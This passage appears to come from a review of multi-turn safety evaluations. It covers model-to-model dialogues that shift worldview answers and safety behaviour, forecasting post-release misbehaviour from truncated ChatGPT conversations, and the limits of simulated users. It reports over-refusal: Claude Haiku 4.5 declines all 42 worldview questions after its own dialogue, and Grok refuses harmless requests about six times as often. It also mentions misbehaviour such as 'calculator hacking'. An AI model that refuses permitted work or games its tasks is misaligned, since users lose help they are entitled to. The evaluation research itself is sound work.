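Conversations might also matter by changing a model's later answers. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had two copies of a model exchange 60 messages. They told each copy in the system prompt that it was talking with another AI agent and could explore anything, and the first message was "Hello!". They then placed the finished dialogue in the model's context and asked it new questions.

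Some questions came from a psychological survey of beliefs about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Others covered 42 topics such as free will and morality. A safety benchmark contained 300 harmful requests about subjects such as chemistry and medicine, and 250 harmless requests tested whether a model refused too often.

Six models each took the surveys after five dialogues, except the 42-topic survey, which they took after only one. Before the dialogues, the models rated the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than the survey's human reference sample did. Their ratings rose on all four scales afterwards. Their answers also moved towards moral relativism and the view that nature is conscious. All the models that had room to improve gave safe responses to the harmful requests more often. The increase was large in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4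 Flash, smaller in Grok 4.3, and very small in GPT-4.1 nano.

The most striking result came from a seventh model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered all 42 worldview questions from an empty context but declined all 42 with its own dialogue in context. In one refusal, it wrote that the conversation had established how little it could know about its own nature. Tests that start from an empty context would have missed these refusals.

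Of the 30 dialogues by the six surveyed models, 21 ended in the spiritual bliss state that Anthropic first described in Claude Opus 4. Safety gains were larger after these dialogues than after the other nine. But four of the models settled into bliss, and they would account for 20 of the 21 if all their dialogues ended there. The other two, Grok and GPT-4.1 nano, mostly did not. Comparing bliss with other endings is therefore almost the same as comparing those four models with the other two, as Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge.

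One of the four was Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic's own tests found no bliss endings from that generation onwards. The two sets of tests used different instructions and different definitions of bliss. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a judge sort each transcript into one of six phases and counted the last two, spiritual convergence and "symbolic compression", as bliss. A long farewell can look like symbolic compression, so they added a rule to filter out such cases.

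The gains could come from the invitation to explore, the length of the context, having any dialogue at all, or the spiritual content, so each of these needs its own control.

| What the model saw before the questions | What it tests | Where they ran it |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI agent." | The effect of a role | All six models |
| The full invitation, without a dialogue | The effect of the prompt | All six models for beliefs |
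| A dialogue that opened with arithmetic | Whether the subject matters | DeepSeek, three dialogues |
| 59 turns of Wikipedia text | Whether length is enough | DeepSeek |
| Another model's bliss dialogue | Whether the content works on any model | Not run |

Belief scores rose from the one-sentence role to the full invitation and again after the dialogue, so the prompt explains only part of the change. The main safety comparison uses the one-sentence role as its control, so the longer invitation is also a possible cause. In DeepSeek, the arithmetic dialogues also made harmful answers less common. Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that much of the safety effect may come from extended dialogue in a stable style, and less of it from spiritual content.

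Only the Wikipedia condition could separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of length. It covers one model and 50 biology requests, and the paper shows its result only in a chart and doesn't discuss it. For the other models, nobody has ruled out length as the cause. Filling in the missing last row would take little work because the dialogues already exist. If Grok became safer after reading Gemini's bliss dialogue, the dialogue's content would matter. If it didn't, the difference would lie in the models.

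A model that answers a request for a dangerous recipe with more poetry about silence may count as safe because it has given nothing harmful, even if it hasn't recognised the danger. The harmless requests test for refusals, which didn't increase in Gemini or DeepSeek, but Grok refused about six times as many of these requests as before. Ordinary chemistry questions with known answers would show whether the models were still useful.

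### One reply to a real conversation

The strongest evidence for a method that needs less compute comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message, and had a new model write just the next reply. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with those measured after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

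Across 60 combinations of release and type of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts on the same categories. In preliminary experiments, simulating more than one turn brought no meaningful improvement.

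This suggests that a realistic history matters more than letting the new model continue it. But the graders looked for misbehaviour only in the last reply, so they would not have counted a slow change over many turns as a failure. The users were also people, who keep bringing a conversation back to what they want. Nobody does this when two copies of a model talk to each other, and each new model may take the conversation to subjects or behaviour that never appeared in the older model's transcripts.

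Williams and colleagues measured how much the older histories distorted their forecasts. Alone, the histories would have put the forecasts off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The imperfect copy of the working environment caused much larger errors. For example, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour called calculator hacking, and the actual rate was 35.2. A conversation test with simulated shops and hotels has the same weakness.

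Testing models on truncated transcripts also requires transcripts that stop just before something interesting happens. Nobody would have written a history leading up to spiral emoji before two copies of Claude had produced one. Live conversations are useful for discovering such behaviour, and replaying fixed histories takes less compute when tracking it afterwards.

### Artificial partners and real ones

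| Study | Baseline without a conversation partner | Comparison with real use |
|---|---|---|
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | None | None |
| Pitre and colleagues | None | None, though people judged the transcripts |
| Mooney and colleagues | Preferences stated alone | None |
| Fadel and colleagues | Solo runs of the same agents | None |
| Lopez-Sola and colleagues | The same questions without the dialogue | None |
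| Williams and colleagues | Single replies are the method itself | Rates after release |

El Kandoussi's isolated models are another baseline, but most of the behaviours counted there need someone to address.

Studies that include people have found that models are unusual conversation partners. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing users on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and made the tested assistants look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which drew participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users also asked more questions and showed more politeness than people did. They were particularly poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

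These findings count against using model conversations to predict how a model will treat people. They are less relevant to deployments in which models talk to each other. The negotiations in *Echoing* at least plausibly resemble such deployments, while conversations between two copies told to discuss anything they like resemble few real jobs. Both kinds of conversation still need to be compared with records of agents at work.

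Even a good correlation with real use would not be enough, because the conversation score has to add something to the cheaper one. Suppose that across many models, a single-answer score and a conversation score each correlate at 0.7 with failures in deployment, and at 0.9 with each other. The single-answer score alone explains 0.7² = 49% of the variance in failures. Both together explain

(0.7² + 0.7² − 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 52%

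so the conversations add 3 points. If the two scores correlated at only 0.3, the same formula would give 75%. A conversation test is most valuable when it disagrees with the single-answer test and is still right about deployment, and showing this would take results from far more models than any of these studies used.

### How long the results last

By the time a study appears, its models are often out of date. The models in *Echoing* date from 2025 or earlier, and Pitre and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The provider of Qwen3 235B retired the model on 9 October 2026, during the worldview study and before Lopez-Sola and colleagues could test it on the harmless requests. They gave the surveys to two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but ran no dialogues with them.

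How well an older model's rate predicts its successor's depends on the behaviour. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales, while GPT-5 echoed in at most 10% of conversations in any sales domain, so the old rate was a poor guide to the new one. Many kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary chat are more stable. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues' forecasts were more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate in only 11 of 20 categories, and no better overall. But they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

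A tester can't know in advance which behaviours will change, so the test has to be small enough to repeat. Rerunning all of *Echoing* would take another 250,000 calls. Testing a new model on ten fixed histories from each of the paper's four domains, with 50 replies to each history, would take 2,000 calls. A few dozen live negotiations could then show whether the model fails in new ways.
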